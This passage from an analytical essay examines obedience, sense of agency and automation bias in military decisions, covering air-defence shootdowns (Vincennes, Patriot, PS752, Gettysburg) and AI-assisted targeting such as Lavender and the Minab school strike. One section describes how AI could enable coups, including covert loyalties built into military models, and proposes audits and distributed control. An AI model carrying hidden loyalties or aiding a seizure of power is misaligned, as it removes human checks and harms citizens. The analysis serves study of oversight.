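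*The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) used a similar task to compare different kinds of military experience in Belgium. Junior cadets and privates tended to have a weak sense of agency even when they chose freely, so orders made little further difference. Senior cadets, who were close to becoming officers, had a stronger sense of agency. This suggests that the effect of military life depends on the role people are trained for, and that training officers to take responsibility might restore the sense of agency that a strict hierarchy reduces.

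However, Caspar and colleagues compared different people rather than following the same ones through their training. Cadets who dislike responsibility may leave before their final year, and officer cadets differ from privates in education and in their reasons for joining. Testing recruits when they enter and again several years later would be more convincing.

Disobedience may also feel different to soldiers. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging experiment, found that officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even when they did so to spare someone. The weaker sense of agency evidently didn't stop the cadets from refusing, but they may find it harder to see disobedience as their own act.

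Estimates of a delay can't show whether someone feels guilty or will check the next order more carefully, and they may not measure agency at all. Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues found in 2019 that people also perceived a shortened delay when they only watched an action in virtual reality, which suggests that seeing one event cause another may be enough to produce the effect. The estimates can also differ from what people report. In *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency*, an experiment in China, people said they felt less control when obeying, whether the result was good or bad. But their implicit sense of agency under coercion, as measured by the estimates, was stronger when the result was good.

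The same disagreement appears in an experiment with AI advice. Salatino and colleagues (2025) had military cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack. The cadets worked without AI, with an AI that favoured attacking and with one that favoured restraint. Their choices shifted with the advice in the hardest cases, where an enemy was present but an attack risked harming others. They said they felt less responsible with either AI, yet their implicit sense of agency was stronger in the hard cases than in the easy ones.

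This fits Cummings's idea of a moral buffer better than the Israeli experiments do, at least in what people say about their responsibility. It also contrasts with the behaviour of the Australian trainees, who ignored labels on objects they could see for themselves. An AI that recommends accepting a risk to civilians gives advice about values, which an operator can't check by looking more closely at the screen. A shift towards its advice isn't necessarily automation bias, because there may be no error for the cadet to catch where reasonable people disagree about the right choice.

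Armed forces could weaken an officer's sense of agency in two ways at once. According to the review *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation*, researchers usually lower it by restricting people's choices or by making the results of their actions less reliable. An officer who must follow a strict order while using software with unpredictable results would experience both. But researchers have yet to show that a weaker sense of agency makes officers check machine outputs less.

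People in a hierarchy can still feel that their actions are their own. Ramos, who authorised the shots that wounded two of his own men, writes that he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his, though his sense of responsibility hadn't prevented the mistake.

### When a robot gives the order

Several researchers have replaced Milgram's experimenter with a robot. At the University of Manitoba, Cormier and colleagues (2013) asked 27 people to rename computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes. When participants tried to stop, the experimenter urged them to continue. Of those with a human experimenter, 86% kept going to the end, compared with 46% of those with a small humanoid robot. The sample is too small to estimate the gap precisely, but nearly half of the robot's group still did dull, pointless work because it told them to.

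In Poland, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) ran a shortened version of Milgram's experiment with ten switches. Eighteen of 20 participants pressed every switch when a robot gave the instructions, the same proportion as when a human did. In an experiment by Robinette and colleagues (2016), a robot led people to a meeting room before smoke and a fire alarm simulated an emergency. All 26 participants then followed the robot to an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving the way they had come in, although half had just seen it make a navigation mistake.

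People can therefore obey machines, but it isn't clear whose authority they are accepting. A robot in a university laboratory was put there by scientists, and the evacuation robot carried a sign identifying it as an emergency guide, so a participant could reasonably think that someone competent had approved both. None of these experiments used soldiers, and a robot that gives instructions differs from software that displays a target and a confidence score.

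A soldier who obeys a commander will not necessarily obey a machine. A commander has legal authority, can punish disobedience and may answer for the result. Software has none of these powers unless somebody connects its output to them. The West Point cadets learn to follow orders every day, yet they followed wrong AI advice less often than civilians did. Whatever the reason, this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that military obedience automatically extends to machines.

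Obedience to a commander does extend to a machine's outputs when the commander orders reliance on them. Under a rule such as "engage every track that the system classifies as hostile", an officer who acts on the machine's label is following a human order, and may distrust the software completely. Headquarters can produce the same result by issuing a machine's nomination as an ordinary strike order. The crew then obeys a person and may not know that the target came from software.

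A commander can also encourage reliance without ordering it, for instance by promoting the officers who clear the most nominations. Lushenko discusses "trust by proxy", in which people come to trust AI by watching how others use it. A commander who visibly accepts every nomination could therefore lead subordinates to trust the system as well as accept its nominations, and this effect could continue after the commander leaves.

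### Training people to question orders

Armed forces also teach judgment, because no commander can foresee everything in a battle. The US Army calls its approach mission command, which draws heavily on the German tradition of *Auftragstaktik*. A commander explains the purpose of a mission and leaves subordinates considerable freedom in how to achieve it. If the situation changes, they should act on that purpose instead of following outdated instructions.

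Under mission command, a machine's recommendation is one means of achieving the commander's purpose, and an officer can reject it if it no longer serves that purpose. But the officer's freedom is mostly over means, so if the commander wants to destroy as many targets as possible before dawn, an officer with initiative may look for ways to approve target nominations faster.

Administrative habits can also weaken doctrine. In *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College described officers who had more compulsory training and paperwork than they had time for. Many routinely certified that they had completed requirements when they hadn't. If officers had to verify every machine nomination, they could likewise end up signing for all the checks while doing few of them.

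Soldiers also have a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, an order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity is always manifestly unlawful, and obeying it is no defence. In Israel in 1956, border police enforcing a curfew at Kafr Qasim killed about 50 Arab citizens, most of whom were coming home from work and didn't know about the curfew. Officers at several other villages disobeyed the same order to shoot curfew-breakers and let people return home. A court convicted some of the killers and said that a "black flag" flies over a manifestly unlawful order. Those convicted were all free within a few years, which must have weakened the warning to others.

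The rule that soldiers must refuse obviously unlawful orders gives less protection against a machine's mistakes. An order to shoot families returning from the fields is obviously unlawful, but an order to bomb an enemy headquarters looks lawful even if the software has mistaken a family home for one. To refuse it, an officer needs both the courage to disobey and a reason to doubt the facts. Legal training can supply some of the courage, but the officer will need other evidence to spot the mistake.

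Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, intervened in the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968. From the air, he saw American soldiers killing villagers who posed no threat. He landed between the soldiers and a group of survivors, told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked the villagers, and had the survivors flown out. His report to his superiors helped to stop the killing. Thompson didn't belong to the infantry company responsible and could see a wide area. Some soldiers on the ground refused to shoot, but they couldn't stop the others. Thompson's example supports giving a reviewer separate information and a separate line of authority.

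Some evidence suggests that ethics training changes soldiers' conduct. Warner and colleagues (2011) assessed a programme for a US Army brigade in Iraq in which leaders discussed film clips and real cases with their soldiers. The share of soldiers who admitted to unnecessarily damaging private property fell from 13.6% in a survey before the training to 5.0% in one afterwards. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36% to 59%. The answers were self-reported and the study had no untrained comparison group, so changes in the fighting may explain part of the improvement. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with Arkin's view that training can't do much about soldiers' conduct in combat.

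### Refusal as a check on power

The freedom to refuse also affects who can take control of a state. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to seize power and wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building. Officers in the elite Alpha Group refused to attack, other units wavered, and the coup collapsed within days. But refusal doesn't always work. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and his troops went in under other officers.

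Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove a check on people who want to seize power. Such people have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn others. If machines can do that work, a small group might need almost nobody's consent. The machines could be openly loyal to one leader, or someone could build in a loyalty that other users don't detect.

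Engineers could train military AI to refuse orders to attack a parliament or fire on peaceful protesters. A well-designed system might refuse more reliably than frightened conscripts, because it would have no career or family to fear for. In 2025, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed more broadly that AI agents should be "law-following", meaning that they refuse to break the law for their users. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want rules against AI helping with coups, along with audits for hidden loyalties.

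A force controlled by copies of one model would probably make the same choice in every unit. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders to cooperate, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing. All ten will cooperate only about 11% of the time. If one model controls all ten units and also has a 20% chance of refusing, the coup will go ahead 80% of the time. The model would have to refuse about 89% of the time to provide the same protection.

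Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. A few refusals can spread, as they did among Milgram's volunteers, but fear can spread too. Plotters can also pick commanders they trust, and they can replace one who refuses, as the Chinese army did. A single software update can't remove the human check, but the check is therefore weaker than the calculation suggests.

Whether machines would provide a better check depends heavily on who can change them. If the head of state can order engineers to retrain the model, it will keep refusing orders only as long as the engineers refuse to retrain it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend spreading control of powerful AI among several parties for this reason. A force could require separate institutions to approve any change to the model, or buy systems from different developers so that one altered model couldn't command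 every unit. Both measures would slow urgent repairs in wartime, and commanders would still have to accept that a machine might wrongly refuse a lawful order at a critical moment.

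## Does the chain of command catch machine errors in air defence?

Air-defence crews have worked with automated tracking for decades, and when they shoot down the wrong aircraft, an official inquiry usually follows. These inquiries cover conditions that the laboratory experiments on crews left out, such as fear, fatigue and radio contact with headquarters. In several of the cases below, somebody had information that might have prevented the shot, but it never reached the person who fired or didn't persuade him.

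### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with Iran's armed forces, and was flying towards the ship. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the airfield, and US intelligence had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend.

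The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and comments from his superiors. Fogarty had the tapes from AEGIS, the ship's combat system, which recorded the airliner's track second by second. The tapes show a steady climb, but many of the crew remembered a descent.

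| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | What crew members reported or remembered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15–16 nautical miles | About 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet (one operator), 7,700 feet (another) |
| 12 nautical miles | 12,370 feet | A drop of 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10 nautical miles, missile launch | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet (one operator), 10,000 feet and falling (another) |
| 8 nautical miles, impact | 13,500 feet | 7,800 feet |

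Soon after the airliner took off, the identification operator saw a military transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He may have picked it up from another aircraft, because his equipment kept querying the area around the airfield until he moved it by hand. AEGIS recorded only the airliner's actual code. He announced a possible F-14 over the internal network, and a crew member then added the label "F-14" to the track on the large screens. On the Vincennes, people entered the wrong label and then saw it on their displays, whereas in the invented air-defence example the wrong label came from the software and misled four people.

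In the last minute, a petty officer who coordinated the air picture began calling out a falling altitude, and he ended up shouting. His own readout would have shown it rising. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, which Arkin cites as a human weakness that machines needn't share. Three other crew members backed the petty officer, but it isn't clear that any of them had reached the conclusion independently. The captain's adviser on air threats had a readout in front of him and didn't check it. He later said that he had worked with these men, knew them to be reliable and had no reason to doubt them.

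The captain, Will Rogers, had his own display set to show the gunboats. The large screens couldn't show altitude in real time, so he depended on what people told him. He had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, but the false altitude reports came only in the last 20 to 30 seconds. He had told his superior that he would fire at 20 miles, but held off because the ship had detected no emissions from a fighter's radar. When an officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

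The admiral in charge of the task force was aboard another ship, in Bahrain. He agreed to the engagement on condition that the Vincennes warned the aircraft first, but he had no time to verify what the ship had told him, so his approval authorised the engagement without adding any evidence for it. USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, had useful evidence. Her captain judged the aircraft harmless, partly because it emitted no radar signals and F-14s had little ability to attack ships. Two of his crew remembered identifying it as a pilgrimage flight and telling an officer, who didn't remember hearing them. The Vincennes had taken tactical command of the Sides minutes earlier, but the timeline contains no sign that the Sides's assessment reached Rogers.

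Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on AEGIS alone. AEGIS supplied a position, speed, altitude and code, which people had to interpret. It couldn't identify types of aircraft, as Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his comments, so Kahn and colleagues go too far when they write that it had identified a civilian aircraft. The crew neglected many correct altitude readings, which is the reverse of automation bias, but they also accepted one piece of machine data, the single military code, too readily. Their expectations explain both mistakes better than a general trust or distrust of machines does.

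Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, and also argued that the crew would have treated an unidentified aircraft as hostile even without the F-14 label. If Crowe was right, the rules of engagement partly explain the decision to fire. In 1987, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. Commanders then received revised rules, which stressed that they didn't have to wait to be shot at. The revision was meant to stop crews from waiting too long, but it also made it easier to fire by mistake.

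The false account also went up the chain of command. The Vincennes reported that it had shot down a descending F-14, and the task force passed this on to Washington as a confirmed kill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving outside its normal air corridor. It had been climbing inside the corridor. Four sailors remembered a descent, and investigators might well have believed them without the tapes.

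### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot accidents during the invasion of Iraq are much closer to ordinary automation bias. In March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the battery's operators thought a missile was coming for them.

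The British board of inquiry, whose summary the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found several causes. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Tornado didn't answer the battery's Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) query, probably because its IFF equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. If they had waited, the aircraft's path would probably have changed enough for the software to reclassify it.

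The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring one. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. This is a fairly strong case for the chain of command, because headquarters could have supplied evidence that didn't come from the battery's radar.

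The day after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 pilot received a cockpit warning that a radar had locked on to him. He assumed the radar belonged to an enemy battery and fired a missile, which damaged a Patriot radar but hurt nobody. The warning was correct that a radar was tracking him, but he misjudged whose it was.

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how a headquarters responded to a report of an incoming ballistic missile by telling a battery to bring its launchers to ready. Headquarters didn't intend this as permission to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode, so the system fired once the launchers were ready. The reported missile was a false track, probably caused by interference between Patriot radars. The chain of command made the error worse because the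 people giving the order didn't understand what it would do in automatic mode.

Kahn and colleagues report that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged trust in the system. Semi-automatic mode, which required a person to confirm the engagement, didn't reliably prevent errors. In some of the 2003 incidents, that person confirmed an engagement on a wrongly identified track.

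A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. During the invasion, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units. The radars therefore made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, enough for even a very rare mistake to happen several times. If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million observations, five million observations would produce five false threats. Patriot engaged nine real ballistic missiles, so five of the 14 apparent missiles, more than a third, would have been friendly aircraft. An operator could therefore have good reason to doubt an alarm, even knowing that the software almost never misread an aircraft.

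John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, investigated why the operators didn't doubt the system. He found that the Army had drilled crews to react quickly and trust it, but had given them little practice in judging when it might be wrong. In his view, a semi-automatic system becomes fully automatic in practice if its crew can't evaluate what it recommends. Crews also spend long periods in which nothing happens, then have to make a decision in seconds. Hawley argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that supervising the machine well takes more expertise than people assume, and he doubted that the Army had changed its training enough.

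The Army added satellite radios to connect Patriot battalions with the headquarters that authorise engagements, and improved the software that classifies tracks. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control. These changes address different failures. Patriot units can learn by radio that a Tornado is returning, but a radio wouldn't have saved White if headquarters had again sent an order without understanding its effect.

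### Flight PS752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq and waited for a response. A few hours later, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 just after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board.

Iran's own accident investigators reported in 2020 and 2021 that the crew had moved their mobile missile launcher and failed to realign it with north, so its display gave directions that were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the international airport therefore appeared to be approaching from somewhere else. The operator tried to report it to his coordination centre, but the message didn't get through. His orders were not to fire without permission if he lost contact, but he fired less than a minute after detecting the aircraft and again about half a minute later.

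The operator trusted a faulty display, but he also disobeyed the rule that should have contained the error, and obeying his commanders would have saved the aircraft. An operator who feared a cruise missile could break an order to wait because the machine's warning seemed more urgent. People who worry that military training makes soldiers obey machines tend to overlook this possibility.

A working radio might also have saved the airliner, since Iranian air traffic controllers were coordinating departures with the military that morning and somebody in the chain should have known that it was leaving. But the operator would have reported the target in the wrong place, and the centre might have looked there, found no scheduled flight and concluded that the target was hostile. To catch the mistake, the centre would have needed to compare his report with its own radar, rather than rely on his bearing,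 and notice that there was no aircraft where he had reported one.

The rule against firing after losing contact was safer than relying on the radio because it didn't depend on anyone diagnosing the fault. However, it also meant that an enemy who jammed communications could stop every battery from firing. Iran could have avoided much of this dilemma by closing its airspace to airliners before it launched its missiles, and the people with the authority to do that had hours to decide rather than seconds.

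This account is less certain than the one for the Vincennes. Iran investigated its own armed forces and gave foreign investigators little access to the evidence. A Revolutionary Guards commander initially said that the operator had ten seconds to decide, which is hard to reconcile with the later timeline. A Canadian government forensic team found no evidence that Iran had planned the shootdown, but it blamed senior officials as well as the operator and thought the official reports did not answer important questions.

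### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two airmen in the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The ship targeted a third jet but didn't fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the Navy's 152-page investigation.

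American aircraft had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis replied with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours. The cruiser's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had been failing on and off for weeks. But the crew believed both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. They marked the jets as "unknown" and then mistook them for cruise missiles.

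TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that information about system faults hadn't properly gone up the chain of command, and that the sailors on watch didn't know the IFF system wasn't working. When IFF is faulty, a track that doesn't reply is more likely to be friendly. Suppose there are ten friendly aircraft near the ship for every enemy missile, and that a healthy IFF system fails to get a reply from 2% of friendly aircraft. There will then be an average of 0.2 silent friendly aircraft per missile, so about 17% of silent tracks will be friendly. If a fault raises the failure rate to 50%, there will be five silent friendly aircraft per missile, and 83% of silent tracks will be friendly. The screen could look the same in both cases, so an operator who doesn't know about the fault can reason well and still recommend shooting at a friendly aircraft.

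The crew had ways to find out more. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators criticised people up and down the chain for missing warning signs, failing to voice concerns and relying too much on the ship's technology, and blamed the captain most. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. This naval term means speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake, much as airlines teach first officers to do.

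The wider strike group had made such backup difficult. The Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it, as TWZ notes, and had no part in planning that night's attack. When the captain learned that strike aircraft had switched to defending the ships, he was surprised enough to call his superiors and voice concern, but the call didn't give him an accurate picture of where the aircraft were.

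After the ship fired, a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on what was supposed to be an enemy missile. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer supervising the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports. The cruiser had launched both missiles within about a minute, so a prompt order might still have come too late for the second jet. But for several more minutes, people in the chain of command had reason to suspect a mistake and gave no order to prevent another.

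The Navy judged the Gettysburg's captain by a different standard from the one it applied to Rogers. In 1988, Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently given the information he used. The Gettysburg investigators held the captain to all the information available to him, including faults that he could have understood and allowed for. This standard gives officers more reason to ask whether their equipment is working. It can also make a captain what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for faults beyond his control. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of the blame and wrote that he had failed to assess the strike group's accumulated risk. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million to correct AEGIS deficiencies.

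### Why accidents can't give rates

| Case | Was the machine right? | What the crew did | Effect of command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vincennes | Yes on altitude, but one code was misleading | Neglected the altitude, accepted the code | Approved without checking |
| Tornado | No | Deferred | Poor link left the crew without a wider picture |
| F-16 and Patriot radar | Yes, a radar was tracking the jet | Pilot assumed an enemy | Unclear |
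| F/A-18, 2003 | No | Deferred | Harmed: an order led to automatic fire |
| PS752 | No, after the crew misaligned it | Deferred, and broke the rule on permission | Link failed, airspace stayed open |
| Gettysburg | No, friendly aircraft appeared as unknown | Relied on faulty systems | Harmed: faults unreported, cease-fire late |

Crews deferred to a wrong machine output in most of these cases, but the cases don't show how often crews defer or whether deferring is more dangerous than overriding the machine. Suppose crews accept the machine's classification 10,000 times and it is wrong 0.1% of the time, while they override it 100 times and are wrong 5% of the time. Deference would then account for ten of the 15 accidents, even though each override was 50 times as likely to go wrong.

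Nobody outside the armed forces knows how often crews catch machine errors. An inquiry follows when a crew shoots down an ally, but rarely when an operator notices that a supposed missile is an airliner and cancels the engagement. Correct engagements also get little study. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times before the Gettysburg accident, but the public record doesn't show how often crews doubted a correct warning or corrected a wrong one. The ship targeted the third F/A-18 but didn't fire, and we know this only because the other two engagements led to an investigation.

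Fogarty's inquiry gives some evidence about the missing cases. The U.S. Department of Defense counted 150 challenges by American ships to aircraft in the region in the month before the Vincennes accident. Of these, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. That suggests crews usually knew which aircraft to worry about, although some challenges may have followed mistakes that they then corrected. On 8 June, a warning from USS Halyburton nearly caused a collision between two airliners near Dubai, when a British Airways flight obeyed the ship's instruction to turn. The incident became known because air traffic controllers formally protested.

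The table lists friendly-fire accidents, so it omits the opposite error of waiting too long to fire. The Stark's crew, for example, had not fired when the Iraqi missiles hit. A procedure designed from the table alone would add delay everywhere, including where delay would kill more people than it saved.

Accidents are better evidence of how mistakes can happen than of how often they do. To estimate how often they happen, a navy could compare what the crew reported with what the system showed for a random sample of recorded tracks, including those where nothing went wrong. AEGIS already recorded enough data in 1988 for much of this comparison.

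## Does human approval hold up in AI-assisted targeting?

Human approval should work better for planned attacks on buildings than for air defence, where crews often have seconds to decide and waiting can kill them. People who plan attacks on buildings usually have hours or days, and sometimes years of intelligence to read. Yet in February 2026 American missiles hit a school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school's football pitch had been visible on commercial satellite images since 2018.

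### How a building gets onto a target list

American forces often pick possible targets long before a war. A former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that specialised analysts designate a building years ahead, under several layers of oversight. The entry may then go unreviewed until commanders consider a strike. Each target has a "basic encyclopedia" number, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, and military agencies and commands are supposed to maintain the intelligence behind it.

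Target databases often fall out of date. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, that the main target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

Once planning for a strike begins, a target nomination goes to intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. American doctrine makes the commander responsible for distinguishing military objects from civilian ones, but "target vetting", a check of the underlying intelligence, is optional. In British practice, as Summers explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (2026), a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should.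 Both advisers rely heavily on someone else to have identified the target correctly.

Decision-support systems now help with most of the targeting process. Israel's Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender lists people it rates as likely members of armed groups. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, covers more of the process. It combines more than 150 data inputs, and American staff use it from the first intelligence work to the later reviews, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Kahn and colleagues write that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff.

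### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account of Lavender in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that the program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some described spending about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Two said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander.

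The officers also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war and found about 90% of them correct. It then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats +972's description of these officers as a "rubber stamp".

An error rate of 10% would mean 3,700 wrong names out of 37,000, but the true figure could easily be different. A sample of 300 names, for example, would be consistent with an error rate of about 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people. The officers told Abraham that the army changed its definition of a militant over time, so an error rate measured under one definition can't be assumed to hold under another. The army also may not have attacked everyone on the list.

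The Israeli military denied much of this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed fighters it could attack, and said it didn't use AI to identify terrorists. It also said its analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal criteria. Defenders of the Israeli process point to its "target room", where legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise suggested targets before a commander decides. Both accounts could be partly true if the army fully reviewed planned attacks on buildings but gave attacks on junior militants a much shorter review, though no public record settles the question.

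Kahn and colleagues, who blame the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted, think the "seconds" claim was likely incorrect. They say so in a hedged footnote that cites only Elizabeth Dwoskin's later reporting from 2024. This is a reason to doubt the 20-second figure, but not enough to dismiss what Abraham's sources told him.

The two explanations are also more similar than they seem. If +972's account is right, commanders had authorised officers to accept Lavender's names wholesale, based on a test the army had run, so an officer who spent 20 seconds on a name was doing what the rules allowed. By that account, commanders made the decision to trust the machine. They also set the limit on civilian deaths, which did not depend on whether anyone believed the software.

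Lowering the score needed to put someone on a target list can greatly increase the number of people wrongly approved, even if officers catch the same share of errors. Suppose that 10,000 people score above 90 and 5% of them aren't fighters, while another 10,000 score between 80 and 90 and 25% of them aren't. Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 80 doubles the list but raises the number of wrong names from 500 to 3,000. If officers catch one wrong name in five, the number of wrong names they approve rises from 400 to 2,400.

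Nobody has published how often operators rejected a name, how often they were right to, or whether they ever took longer than their orders required, so it is unclear how much they deferred to the machine of their own accord. The Israeli personnel in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments were, if anything, warier of software than of human intelligence officers, which fits the idea that orders mattered more than deference. Still, even a sceptical officer could not have caught a male civil defence worker whom Lavender had mistaken for a fighter by checking the target's sex.

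### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces reportedly hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the compound of the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school. According to the Bloomberg investigation, more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an NPR interview, cites the news outlet Drop Site's count of at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Iranian authorities reported at least 175 deaths, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

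The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the American target database still classified it that way.

| When | What happened | Why the school stayed on the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013–2017 | A fence, then walls and separate entrances, divided the school from the base | Nobody changed the classification |
| 2018 | Commercial images showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | Nobody changed the classification |
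| 2019 | An American analyst recorded the changes | The analyst's tool had no link to the target database |
| Days before the war | Planners assessed more than 1,000 possible targets | Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data |
| Final reviews | Analysts, lawyers and commanders looked at the nomination | They all relied on the same classification |

The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that confidence in the classification remained high throughout these reviews. The reviewers all relied on the same faulty information, so another lawyer would have done little good, though someone with a different source of evidence might have helped. US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the operation, had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm looked at the site.

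The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school, but images from 2019 should have shown the walls and the football pitch. The images may have been older than reported, or they may have shown the changes and nobody recognised what they meant. Newer images would fix only the first of these problems.

The evidence on automation bias is mixed. Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. If they treated the absence of a flag as proof that the data was sound, they made an omission error, much as Skitka's students did when the aid gave no alert.

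CNN's sources described something close to the opposite, in which people overrode a machine output that was right. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three of them said the platform for developing targets did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Senior commanders bypassed those warnings and approved the strikes anyway, a decision two of the sources attributed to "expediency" in a CNN report carried by KEYT.

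Both accounts could be accurate. Commanders might have waived the warnings for a whole batch of targets, and people later in the process might then have seen ordinary entries and assumed the system had checked them. This is a guess, but it would explain how one headquarters could both ignore its software and trust it too much in the same week.

### What Maven did

Officials told Bloomberg that the school's entry went into Maven along with other possible targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day. That suggests Maven helped to rank the site, but doesn't show that Maven nominated it. Gupta (2026) notes in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* that a former senior defence official warned the Washington Post against assuming it did, because the site had probably been on target lists for years. NDTV's headline, which blames an AI "kill chain", therefore claims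 more than the reporting establishes.

Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which was used inside Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that it does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. An analyst might well turn a point of interest into a nomination with one click, so the two accounts may differ less than they seem to, but nobody has published the records that would settle this. Centcom, citing the investigation, declined to comment on the strike for a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

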